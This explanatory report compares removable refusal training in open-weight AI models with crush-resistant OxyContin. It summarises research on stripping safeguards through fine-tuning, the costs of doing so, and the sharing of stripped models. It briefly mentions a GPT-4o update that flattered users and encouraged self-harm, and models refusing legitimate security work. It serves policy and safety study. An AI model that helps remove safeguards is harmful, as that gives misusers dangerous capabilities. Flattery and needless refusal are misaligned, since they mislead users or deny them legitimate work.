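# What removable safeguards in open-weight AI models accomplish: the evidence from abuse-deterrent opioids

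## Crush-resistant pills and safety-trained open models

A removable safeguard is a protection that a product's holder can disable while keeping most of the product's usefulness. Developers of open-weight AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, then publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. A person who downloads a model can undo its refusal training. Some prescription opioids also have removable safeguards. They come in abuse-deterrent formulations (ADFs), which are harder or less rewarding to abuse than the ordinary versions. The best-known example is the painkiller OxyContin, whose maker, Purdue Pharma, changed the tablet in 2010 to resist crushing. Some users found ways around the new tablet, and others switched to a different drug.

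There are more than fifteen years of surveys, sales figures and death records for that tablet. The comparable record for open-weight models is thin, so this report uses the tablet to help think about removable safeguards. The analogy is not established in either field, and it fits some questions better than others.

### Weights, and how a model comes to refuse

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training gradually adjusts until the output is what the developer wants. Whatever the model has learned is stored in its weights.

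It takes a large company to make a model like gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, but almost anyone can copy it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips to train. The finished file is about 61 gibibytes, small enough for a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

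Publishing the weights means putting that file on a public website. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers usually keep back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The term "open source", which people often use for these models, therefore overstates how open they are. Outsiders can still fine-tune a model by continuing its training on their own examples. Much of the benefit of openness comes from users running and adapting the models themselves. A clinic can use one without sending patient records elsewhere, and a small company can adapt one to a language that the large developers neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open models less than a year behind the leading closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

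Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from trillions of words and word fragments, and acquires most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. At that point it does not yet consistently refuse any kind of request. It learns to refuse through safety training, in the second stage. Typically, the developer collects requests the model should refuse, has the model respond, scores refusals above compliant answers, and adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a variant called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that this method significantly improved on earlier safety training.

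Safety training makes a harmful answer less likely, but it doesn't remove the knowledge the model would use to write one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review evidence that a model's knowledge is hard to remove or even to alter much. Refusals are easier to change. A new holder of the model can reduce them through further training while leaving the knowledge intact, which produces a stripped model. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

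### Why the provider's other defences stay behind

Companies that keep their weights private have safeguards besides the model's refusals. A user of a closed model sends each request to the company's computers, where the company can filter both the request and the model's answer. It can also keep logs, ask customers who they are, and close the accounts of those who misuse the service. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine, where the company cannot apply these defences. A developer may ship a filter with an open model, but the user decides whether to run it. Casper and colleagues describe such external tools as trivial to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches the same judgement.

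The developer of an open-weight model also cannot recall a flawed version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but existing copies would still work.

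Safety training therefore has to do alone what a closed provider does with several defences. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls it the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. The framework also recommends leaving hazardous material out of the pre-training data, on the ground that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. This seems to contradict the first claim, since the effect of filtering also lasts after release. The two statements are compatible if refusal is understood as a behaviour that has to survive whatever the new holder does to the model, and filtering as leaving a gap in the model's knowledge that needs no upkeep, although someone may fill it.

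### Extended-release opioids and the 2010 OxyContin

Oxycodone is an opioid similar to morphine. An ordinary tablet acts quickly and wears off within hours, so a patient in constant pain has to keep taking more. OxyContin, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in December 1995, is an extended-release tablet that delivers oxycodone gradually over 12 hours. To last that long, each tablet has to contain a large amount of the drug (American College of Physicians, *OxyContin redesigned to reduce risk of abuse*, I.M. Matters, 2010). The original strengths ranged from 10 to 160 milligrams.

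The original OxyContin tablet's structure slowed the release of the drug, so when the tablet was crushed, a supply meant to last half a day reached the body at once. The manufacturer's label carried a warning that this could release a potentially fatal dose (*Exhibit 1031 OxyContin Label 2001*, 2001). The rapid release also attracted people seeking a high.

FDA officials initially thought that OxyContin's delayed effect would make it less attractive to abuse, and the first label included a false statement saying so, according to Alpert, Powell and Pacula in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. Purdue built its marketing on the claim. By 2010, OxyContin's sales exceeded $3 billion a year, and it had become one of the most widely abused opioids in the country.

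The FDA approved a new version of OxyContin on 5 April 2010, and on 10 August Purdue told the agency that it had stopped shipping the old one. Purdue kept the active drug and its medical purpose the same but changed the tablet's physical and chemical make-up. According to the FDA's legal notice, *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013), the new tablet resisted crushing, breaking and dissolving better than the old one and slowly turned into a thick gel in water, which made it hard to inject. Tampering was harder but still unsafe, and the FDA-approved label still included an instruction not to crush the tablet.

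In that notice, the FDA also concluded that the original tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, since both versions relieved pain equally well and the original was easier to abuse. It therefore refused to consider generic copies of it. In the same week, the agency let Purdue describe the new tablet's deterrent properties on the label. The FDA (2013) expected the new tablet to make injection difficult and to reduce snorting, but added that abuse by these routes, and by mouth, remained possible.

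### Five designs and their counterparts in AI

Crush resistance is one design among several. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), a guidance document for manufacturers, sorts them by how they work, and also leaves room for combinations and for novel approaches. (The agency avoids the phrase "tamper-resistant" because US rules already use it for packaging. AI researchers have adopted it for models that withstand harmful retraining.)

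Physical and chemical barriers, such as those in the new OxyContin, make a tablet hard to crush or the drug hard to extract. Refusal training resembles this type of deterrent most closely. The tablet still contains the full dose, just as the model still contains the full knowledge, and the protection makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

A prodrug has little or no opioid effect until enzymes in the body convert it into the active drug, so a person who tampers with the tablet does not find the active drug there ready for use. Of the five types, this is the closest to data filtering, which leaves dangerous knowledge out of a model, because in both cases what a misuser wants is missing from the product as supplied. But data filtering goes further than any painkiller can. To relieve pain, a prodrug must turn into an active opioid in everyone who takes it properly, while a model that never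 learned about dangerous pathogens does not acquire that knowledge through normal use.

The other three types of abuse deterrent have weaker counterparts in AI. Some manufacturers seal an antagonist, a substance that blocks the opioid's effect, inside the tablet so that it acts only if someone tampers with the tablet. The AI counterpart would be training that makes harmful modification unrewarding, but Tse and colleagues report that robust versions of tamper-resistant training have been difficult to achieve. Other manufacturers add an aversive ingredient, such as one that irritates the nose when a person snorts the drug. AI companies penalize misuse by closing accounts, which doesn't work against someone who needs no account. Finally, a delivery system such as an implant or a long-acting injection keeps the drug out of the patient's hands. A closed model similarly gives users its outputs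 but not its weights, so it is an alternative to publishing weights, not a way to protect published ones.

Developers can combine designs, as drug makers do. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss, then trained the model to refuse. It is unclear whether the filter accomplished much. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss and others that found it sharply reduced what models knew about biological hazards. They suspect that the details of the method matter.

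### Why neither protection can be complete

The comparison rests on an argument about what both products are for. It has four steps:

1. An opioid is useful because the drug reaches the patient, and a model is useful because its knowledge and skill reach the user.
2. People who misuse the product often want that same drug, or that same knowledge and skill.
3. Once the product has left the maker's control, nothing inside a tablet or a file can establish who is holding it or why.
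4. A safeguard inside the product must therefore let the active content through to legitimate users, and whatever lets it through to them leaves some way for others to get it.

The FDA expects that some abuse of opioid products may always remain, because a painkiller eventually has to release its drug into the patient's body. The plainest case is a person who swallows too many intact tablets, which then release the drug as designed. Similarly, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is therefore to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

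The argument is stronger for pills than for models. An opioid tablet has a single active ingredient, and taking it out leaves nothing worth prescribing. A model has thousands of uses, and a developer could remove most of its knowledge of dangerous pathogens while leaving it good at translation or bookkeeping. For a subject like that, the second step fails for most legitimate users, who never wanted the hazardous knowledge. The protection is still incomplete, because someone can put the knowledge back through further training or by giving the model the relevant documents. The argument applies fully where the same knowledge is both harmful and useful. In computer security, for example, a person has to find a flaw in a program before repairing or exploiting it.

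The FDA defines abuse-deterrent properties as those that "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse", and by that standard a protection that some people defeat may still be worth having. The agency also recognises that protection can make things harder for legitimate users. Some patients had crushed the old OxyContin to sprinkle it on food or take it through a feeding tube, and the FDA wants crushable or liquid opioids to stay available for people in hospice care or with trouble swallowing. Safety training causes a similar problem when a model refuses to help a security engineer whose question sounds like an attacker's.

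The FDA distinguishes "abuse," which means taking a drug for its psychological or physiological effect, from "misuse," which means taking it for treatment but in the wrong way. Writers on AI use "misuse" for any harmful use, which can confuse readers who know the FDA's terms. The broader sense is more convenient for discussing both products together.

### Where the two products differ

A tablet can be taken only once, but a model is a file that can be copied perfectly, so after one skilled person removes its safeguards, everyone who downloads the modified version can use it without repeating the work. The unprotected OxyContin left pharmacies after Purdue stopped shipping it, while older open models remain available permanently, including some with weaker safeguards than their successors. Dependence drives much opioid misuse and gives people blocked at one source a pressing reason to find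 another, including heroin. Most people who ask a model for something harmful have no similar need.

An opioid overdose kills the person who took the drug, whereas a cyberattack planned with a model's help injures people who had no part in the decision. Drug makers also need the FDA's approval before they sell a tablet, and the FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* describes the further studies the agency requires once a brand-name product with a deterrence claim is on sale. By contrast, Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that open-weight releases had no commonly adopted standard. Opioid misuse leaves traces in prescription data, calls to poison centres and death certificates, but developers have no record of what people ask a downloaded model they run at home.

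## How much effort removal takes

People often conflate three questions about removable safeguards: whether anyone can defeat the safeguard, how much effort that takes, and how many people actually do it. A safeguard that an expert can break in an afternoon may still stop nearly everyone else. But if one person breaks a safeguard and shares the result, it may stop nobody, even if breaking it took enormous effort.

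The evidence on pills and the evidence on models also measure different things. Researchers who study OxyContin have mostly surveyed users about what they did, which gives a defeat rate, the share of a stated group who got past the safeguard. Researchers who study open-weight models have mostly tried to remove the safeguards, which shows whether removal is possible and roughly how much effort it takes. If a third of surveyed users defeated a pill and researchers removed the safeguards from every model they tested, the pill's protection isn't necessarily stronger.

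### The users who defeated the new OxyContin

*Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States* (Cicero and Ellis, 2015) uses data from a continuing survey of people entering treatment for opioid use disorder. Between January 2009 and June 2014, 10,784 people at more than 150 treatment programmes in 48 states filled in an anonymous questionnaire about the opioids they had abused in the previous month, a response rate of 82%. In May and June 2014, the researchers also questioned 244 patients in more detail, online and by email, about how the new tablet had affected them.

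In the first half of 2009, 45.1% of the people entering treatment had abused OxyContin in the past month. By the second half of 2012, two years after the new tablet arrived, the share had fallen to 26.0%. It then stayed between 25% and 30% until the study ended in mid-2014, when it was 26.7%.

These figures are shares of the people entering treatment, so OxyContin's share could have fallen even if just as many people were abusing the tablet. The survey included people whose main drug was heroin, and heroin use among the respondents rose throughout the period. An influx of heroin users would have lowered OxyContin's share, and this may explain some of the drop. But the drop came soon after the tablet was changed, which suggests that the new design had a real effect.

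To explain the plateau, Cicero and Ellis looked at the 88 people in the smaller group who had used both versions of OxyContin to get high. Thirty (34%) had defeated the new tablet's safeguards and still mainly injected or snorted it. Another 38 (43%) had mainly injected or snorted the old tablet but mainly swallowed the new one. The remaining 20 (23%) had mainly swallowed both, so the new tablet's resistance to crushing made no difference to them.

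The 34% depends heavily on the choice of group. Excluding people who had always swallowed the tablet, and so had no reason to defeat it, raises the figure to 44% (30 of 68). Including all 153 interviewees who had ever abused the original OxyContin lowers it to 20%. The figure also depends on what counts as defeat. The 34% covers people who still injected or snorted the drug as their main route, but about half of those who had used both versions had injected or snorted the new one at least once, compared with 93% for the old one.

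These percentages don't measure how many of the original users could have defeated the new tablet, because the group of 88 leaves out everyone who gave up OxyContin when the tablet changed. Some of those people may have tried to defeat it and failed, and others may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. One person who succeeded had searched the internet for other users' experience and reported, "It was time consuming, but it worked." Cicero and Ellis suggest that the work could eventually become so great that many users would change how they took the drug or switch to another one, which they regard as the best result any abuse-deterrent formulation can achieve.

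The researchers asked the 153 people who had abused the original OxyContin whether the new tablet had affected which drugs they used. Fifty-one had carried on with OxyContin, and another 51 had replaced it with something else. Forty-six had not used OxyContin enough for the change to matter, and five had stopped using drugs to get high. Of the 37 who gave a usable answer about what they had switched to, 26 named heroin, and 17 of them said it was cheaper and easier to get. More people in this group replaced OxyContin than defeated the new tablet's safeguard, so a low defeat rate can't by itself show that a safeguard reduced drug abuse overall.

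The study has some weaknesses. People in treatment may not resemble people who use opioids occasionally, and only those with internet access who agreed to give up their anonymity received the detailed questions. The money for the main survey came through a Denver hospital authority that collects subscription fees from 14 drug companies. The researchers state that the funders had no role in the design, analysis or publication.

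### The same 23 people as 4% and as 41%

A more recent survey shows how much a result can depend on which group is studied. Xtampza ER, an extended-release oxycodone capsule that went on sale in 2016, holds the drug in tiny beads designed to release it slowly even after tampering. *Motivations, perceived risk, and tampering of XTAMPZA ER and abuse-deterrent opioid drugs* (Burkett, Dart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021–2022 survey of 628 American adults who had used an oxycodone or hydrocodone product non-medically in the past year. Non-medical use meant use that no health professional had directed. Collegium Pharmaceuticals, which sells Xtampza ER, paid for the work but took no part in collecting or interpreting the data.

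Only 56 of the 628 had used Xtampza ER non-medically, and 23 of them had tampered with it. Those 23 people are 3.7% of the whole sample and 41.1% of the people who had used the drug non-medically. The choice of group also reverses the ranking of the drugs. Xtampza ER comes out best by one measure and worst by the other:

| Drug | Non-medical users | Tampered with it | Share of all 628 | Share of the drug's non-medical users |
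|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xtampza ER | 56 | 23 | 3.7% | 41.1% |
| Other abuse-deterrent extended-release opioids | 256 | 81 | 12.9% | 31.6% |
| Extended-release opioids without a deterrent | 459 | 103 | 16.4% | 22.4% |
| Immediate-release oxycodone | 225 | 67 | 10.7% | 29.8% |

(Respondents could report more than one drug.)

The lower figure for Xtampza ER reflects how few people had the drug as well as its design. The higher figure leaves rarity out but describes an unusual group. On a standard questionnaire about drug problems, 36% of the Xtampza ER users scored in the moderate to severe range, compared with 17% of the whole sample. Burkett and colleagues suggest that doctors may prescribe abuse-deterrent opioids more readily to patients they already worry about. If so, the people most likely to tamper with any pill would be concentrated among users of the best-protected one. The group also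 had only 56 people, so the ordinary margin of error runs from roughly 28% to 54%.

Tampering also doesn't always defeat the safeguard. Of the 23 people who tampered with Xtampza ER, most did so in ways that would probably have left the slow release working. Twenty wanted to feel the effects sooner, 19 wanted a stronger high, and 17 wanted the capsule to be easier to swallow. Most people who had tampered with any of the drugs believed that it had worked, but the survey data can't confirm this. The 41% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the defeat rate in this group.

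An official estimating how much tampering a drug adds to a country's opioid problem needs to know what share of a broad population tampers with it, while someone judging how well the capsule resists tampering needs the share among people inclined to misuse it. The same choice would arise in a survey of open-weight models. The share of all users who have run a model with its safeguards removed could be tiny even if the share was large among people seeking help that the safeguards are meant to block.

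### What happens when experts attack a model

Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, for under $200 of computing within months of its release in 2023. That result covers only one model and one research team, and later teams' results were hard to compare because they used different models, attacks and measures of success.

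In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five had extra protection against tampering. For each combination of model and method, they tried up to 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored the altered models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for complying with harmful requests and giving specific, convincing answers.

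Tampering can damage a model so badly that its harmful answers are of little use. When the researchers set no limit on damage, one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score. Even with this limit, at least one tampering method worked on each model. The worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no extra protection. In early trials, larger models were no more resistant. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88, and a 70-billion-parameter one reached 0.93.

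The extra protections achieved little. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that safeguards built with TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, survived hundreds of steps of further training. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.) Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst-case score of one Llama model by 0.12. But before anyone tampered with it, the protected model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

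The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the length of the tampering and the amount of harmful material in it, and tuned the defences to match, one defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model, the same defence cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and neither of the defences tuned in this way withstood the full attack. It seems developers can provide some protection against careless or half-hearted attempts, and perhaps against accidental damage, but they can't yet stop a competent person who keeps trying.

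These results show what a skilled attacker with time and equipment can do. They resemble a laboratory test of a pill more than a survey of its users, so they don't measure what share of people who download a model ever try to remove its safeguards.

### What a stripped model loses, and why size matters

An attacker can remove a model's safeguards and keep nearly all of its usefulness. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of removal on two families of models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Removal barely changed how many questions the models answered correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous biology. One kind of removal lowered the quality of their written answers to harmless trivia questions, with ratings falling by 10 to 30 percentage points in the Llama models, though the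 loss was smaller in larger models. Another kind had almost no effect on quality.

The researchers also asked how much safety training holds back. They used a simple estimate:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

Accuracy is the share of the multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it agrees to help with. A model scores zero if either its accuracy or its compliance is zero. The "safety gap" is the model's score after its safeguards are removed minus its score before.

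With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and their effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. After removal, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and about 85% for the largest (405 billion). If both complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81. The gap widens because the larger model has more knowledge that its refusals had withheld. A developer who tests only the protected versions would see little difference between the two.

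The estimate is limited by its multiple-choice questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and which a model guessing at random would get right a quarter of the time. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the danger if models handle real harmful requests less well than the stand-ins. They also found that the largest model took more effort to strip. Their standard software couldn't do it on the eight high-end processors they had, so they wrote a separate procedure for a compressed copy. A larger model costs more to strip, but the stripped model is also more capable.

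### Training data that leaves the knowledge out

All these results concern refusals. When a developer has filtered the training data, an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard that is. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The stricter of the two filters removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on tests of unrelated knowledge.

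The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about the subject after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Safeguards added after the main training had generally failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as much training. Training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards that the researchers had added for comparison.

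These numbers aren't directly comparable to those for refusal training. Removing refusals changes how a model responds, and a few dozen examples can be enough, whereas defeating a filter means teaching the model a subject. The tests also confirmed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the question.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The collection of texts and test questions they borrowed cost its makers over $200,000 to build, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. An attacker who needed accurate and truly dangerous material might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Nobody yet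 knows how much material such an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

The experiment covered one subject and one size of model, and there is some evidence against relying on filters in other cases. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, left dangerous pathogens out of its training data. Scale AI, working with several universities and research groups, found that harmful knowledge may still persist inside the model and that common techniques can recover it. Even after a filter removes a document or a genome, a capable model may be able to work out its contents from the remaining data.

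### How expensive removal would have to be

The experiment with filtered data also gives a starting point for a calculation about money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. At about $6 per processor-hour, that comes to roughly $200. It's tempting to call this the price of undoing the best available protection on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the filtered models withstood the attack. The $200 is therefore a minimum for the computing, and it leaves out the cost of the training material. (The $200 spent on Llama 2-Chat in 2023 paid for a successful attack on ordinary refusal training, in a model ten times as large.)

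Suppose that a developer wants to keep removal out of reach of anyone with less than $10,000 to spend, and wants the barrier to last for three years while others prepare defences. A removal cost of $10,000 today won't be enough, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, then the cost today must be at least

*$10,000 × r³*

The answer depends heavily on *r*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If nothing else changes, the removal cost today has to be about $27,000. Epoch AI also estimates that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these trends lower costs by a factor of about 4.2 each year, or 74 over three years. The removal cost today would then have to be about $740,000, which is about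 3,700 times the $200 that the filtered models are known to have withstood.

The larger figure rests on several assumptions:

- **Progress continues at the same pace.** Better training methods tend to arrive in jumps, so the trend could turn out slower or faster.
- **The savings carry over to removal.** Epoch AI's estimate concerns training models to a given level of performance. Methods that make this cheaper may not make it equally cheap to strip a model or to teach it a missing subject.
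- **Computing is the only cost.** Training material and expertise could cost more than the processors. On the other hand, AI systems increasingly do programming work that an attacker would once have needed an engineer for.
- **$10,000 is the right budget.** Someone able to produce a biological weapon in a laboratory would probably have more than that to spend.

The calculation also starts from a small model. One way to allow for size is to suppose that the removal cost grows as a power of the number of parameters:

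*cost = $200 × (parameters ÷ 7 billion)ᵏ*

If altering a larger model takes the same number of steps, *k* is about 1, because the cost of each step is roughly proportional to the model's size. A 700-billion-parameter model would then cost about $20,000 to alter, slightly less than the $27,000 needed if only hardware improves. For the cost to reach $740,000, *k* would have to be about 1.8. *k* could also be below 1, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. Researchers don't appear to have published measurements that would determine *k*.

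Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train a comparable model without it, so the cost of training also limits the protection a safeguard can give. That cost is falling too. If it falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years, and even a perfect safeguard on it would be a much lower barrier by then. At most, a high removal cost gives developers some time to prepare other defences.

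### One removal, many users

The calculation so far has treated each attacker as having to remove the safeguard alone. This is roughly true of pills. Knowledge of how to defeat a tablet can spread, as it did among the people whom Cicero and Ellis questioned, but users still have to defeat each tablet separately, and those who are tired, impatient or unskilled may give up at any point.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the stripped model as well as the method, and people have already published many such models. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of attacker, from ordinary users who never alter a model's weights to organisations with resources like a developer's. They note that the levels can't be considered separately, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and release a version for ordinary users to run.

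Suppose that a safeguard really did cost $740,000 to remove. A thousand people could split the bill at $740 each, or one wealthy group could pay all of it and give the model away. To keep a stripped model out of circulation, the cost has to exceed the budget of the richest party willing to publish one, and the budget of a typical misuser hardly matters. A cost of $10,000 might deter most individuals acting alone and still fail completely, because only one person or organisation has to pay it and publish the result.

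Someone who downloads a copy with the safeguards already removed avoids the work of altering the model but still has to pay to run it. That expense is modest for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, but for the largest models it can be a real obstacle, to legitimate users as much as to anyone else. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run as well as to alter, and they expect the risk from these models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

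## Whom a small obstacle deters

A copy of a model with its safeguards removed helps only the people who look for one. Others may give up when the model refuses, even though they could have got past the refusal with a little work. Friction is the effort a safeguard adds to misuse without making it impossible. Deterrence is the misuse a safeguard prevents, whether or not the person could have defeated it. How many people a safeguard deters depends as much on the people as on the safeguard.

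### A threshold for each person

The simplest way to connect friction with deterrence is a threshold model. Call someone a would-be misuser if they would misuse a product that had no safeguard. Such a person removes the safeguard when

*v > c*

where *v* is the value of the misuse to that person and *c* is the removal cost, counting time and trouble as well as money. The share deterred is then the share of would-be misusers whose *v* is no higher than *c*.

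Making removal harder therefore deters only people whose *v* lies between the old difficulty and the new one. A small obstacle stops most of the people who want the misuse only slightly, but once only determined people are left, even a large increase in difficulty may stop nobody.

In practice *c* varies between people too. An engineer may need minutes for a job that would take a novice a weekend, and someone who has never heard of models with their safeguards removed may assume that a refusal is final. A person who can easily get the same thing elsewhere gains little by misusing this particular product, so a slight obstacle is enough to send them away. In the threshold model that person is deterred, although the harm may still happen.

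Someone who strips a model's safeguards does the work once for all later uses, while a pill user has to defeat the deterrent in each tablet. For a person who expects to misuse the model *n* times, removal is worthwhile if *n × v > c*, where *v* is the value of each misuse to that person and *c* is the effort of removal. Eight hours of work spread over 100 uses comes to less than five minutes per use. The same effort therefore deters fewer people from misusing a model than from misusing a pill.

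### An invented example

In an invented example, 1,000 people want to misuse an open-weight model. If removing the safeguard takes an hour, 700 of them give up. If it takes a day, another 250 give up, and the remaining 50 persist however long it takes. A safeguard that takes a day to remove therefore deters 95% of the group, even if every one of them could defeat it. Making removal take a week would deter nobody else.

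If someone then publishes a copy with the safeguards already removed, the effort falls from a day to the ten minutes it takes to find and download it. The 250 people who would have spent an hour but not a day now misuse the model. Some of the 700 do too, but we can't tell how many because we know only that an hour is too long for them. The total is therefore between 300 and 1,000 people, or 6 to 20 times as many as before. Where it falls in that range depends on how people respond to a delay of a few minutes, and surveys of determined users provide little evidence about that.

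Counting people can also mislead, because some do much more harm than others. If each of the 50 persistent misusers does 100 times as much harm as each of the 950 others, the 50 account for 5,000 units of harm and the others for 950. In that case, before the stripped copy appeared, the safeguard deterred 95% of the misusers but prevented only 16% of the harm.

### What the new OxyContin tablet deterred

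The 2010 OxyContin tablet tests the threshold model because it was harder to inject or snort but not to swallow. The model predicts that injection and snorting will fall sharply, and that overall abuse will fall less because some people will switch to swallowing. It also predicts that some abuse will persist, and the share of people entering treatment who had abused OxyContin did level off at about a quarter.

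When the FDA approved the tablet, it required Purdue to find out whether the new design reduced abuse, overdose and death in the community. In *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, Sidney Wolfe (2020) of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the agency's advisers had to wait almost ten years for the answer. Two advisory committees considered four studies in September 2020. The medical news outlet The Hospitalist (2020) reported the results and the votes, and Wolfe quoted the FDA's assessments in testimony to the committees.

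| Whom the study covered | Size | Result for OxyContin | FDA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed for drug problems or entering treatment | 66,897 assessments | Injection and snorting down by up to 52% | Non-oral abuse fell, but the evidence on overall abuse was not compelling |
| Callers to poison centres | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional exposure down by up to 28% | Wider trends may explain the fall |
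| People entering methadone clinics or other treatment | 63,528 people | Abuse down by up to 27%, route not recorded | Mixed and not compelling |
| Patients dispensed an opioid | 297,836 on OxyContin, 659,673 on a comparison drug | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdose risk |

The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing. Only two members voted that it had reduced overall abuse, and one that it had reduced overdoses. Most who voted yes on the first question cited the first study, though few thought the evidence better than moderate. The members never agreed on how large a reduction had to be to count as meaningful.

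Their main doubt was about confounding, which occurs when something else changes at the same time and produces some of the effect. After 2010, more treatment centres opened and the authorities cracked down on "pill mills", where doctors prescribed opioids freely. Opioid prescriptions peaked in 2012 and had fallen 41% by 2019. Researchers allowed for such trends by comparing OxyContin with other opioids, such as extended-release morphine, because a national trend should affect them all.

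That comparison can't correct for changes that affected OxyContin alone. Some doctors may have given the new tablet only to patients they considered risky, which would make it look worse than it was. Some patients may have chosen immediate-release oxycodone instead, which would make the new tablet look better without necessarily preventing any abuse. Nobody knows which of these biases was larger.

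The overdose study is also limited because it covered patients who had been prescribed an opioid, so it would largely have missed people who got OxyContin from a dealer or a friend. Finding no effect among patients doesn't rule out an effect among those people. Still, the result isn't surprising. According to Wolfe, the FDA's advisers had warned before approval that the new tablet wouldn't protect people who swallowed too many intact tablets. Abuse-deterrent products also made up only about 2% of opioid prescriptions, so they couldn't have had much effect on the national death toll even if they had worked perfectly.

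### Larger falls in earlier studies

Earlier research had suggested much larger effects. Dart, Iwanicki and colleagues (2017), in *Do abuse deterrent opioid formulations work?*, reviewed 44 reports and found that measures of OxyContin abuse had fallen by 10% to 90%. In one analysis, the rate of abuse cases reported to poison centres was 75% lower five years after the change. That figure includes the fall from all causes over the period, whereas the 28% in the study reviewed in 2020 is the drop immediately after the new tablet arrived. Dart and colleagues judged the bias and confounding in this literature to be substantial. Dart later spoke in Purdue's part of the 2020 meeting, according to the FDA's agenda, *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020).

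The review also has some evidence about *v*, the value of the misuse to the person. The average street price of OxyContin fell by 57% in the five years after the change, while doctors were prescribing less of it. A smaller supply would normally push the price up, so the fall suggests that buyers wanted the drug less. This fits the threshold model if the new tablet was worth less to people who injected or snorted it. Cheap heroin may also have reduced demand, although according to the review, heroin use surged only after OxyContin abuse had begun to fall.

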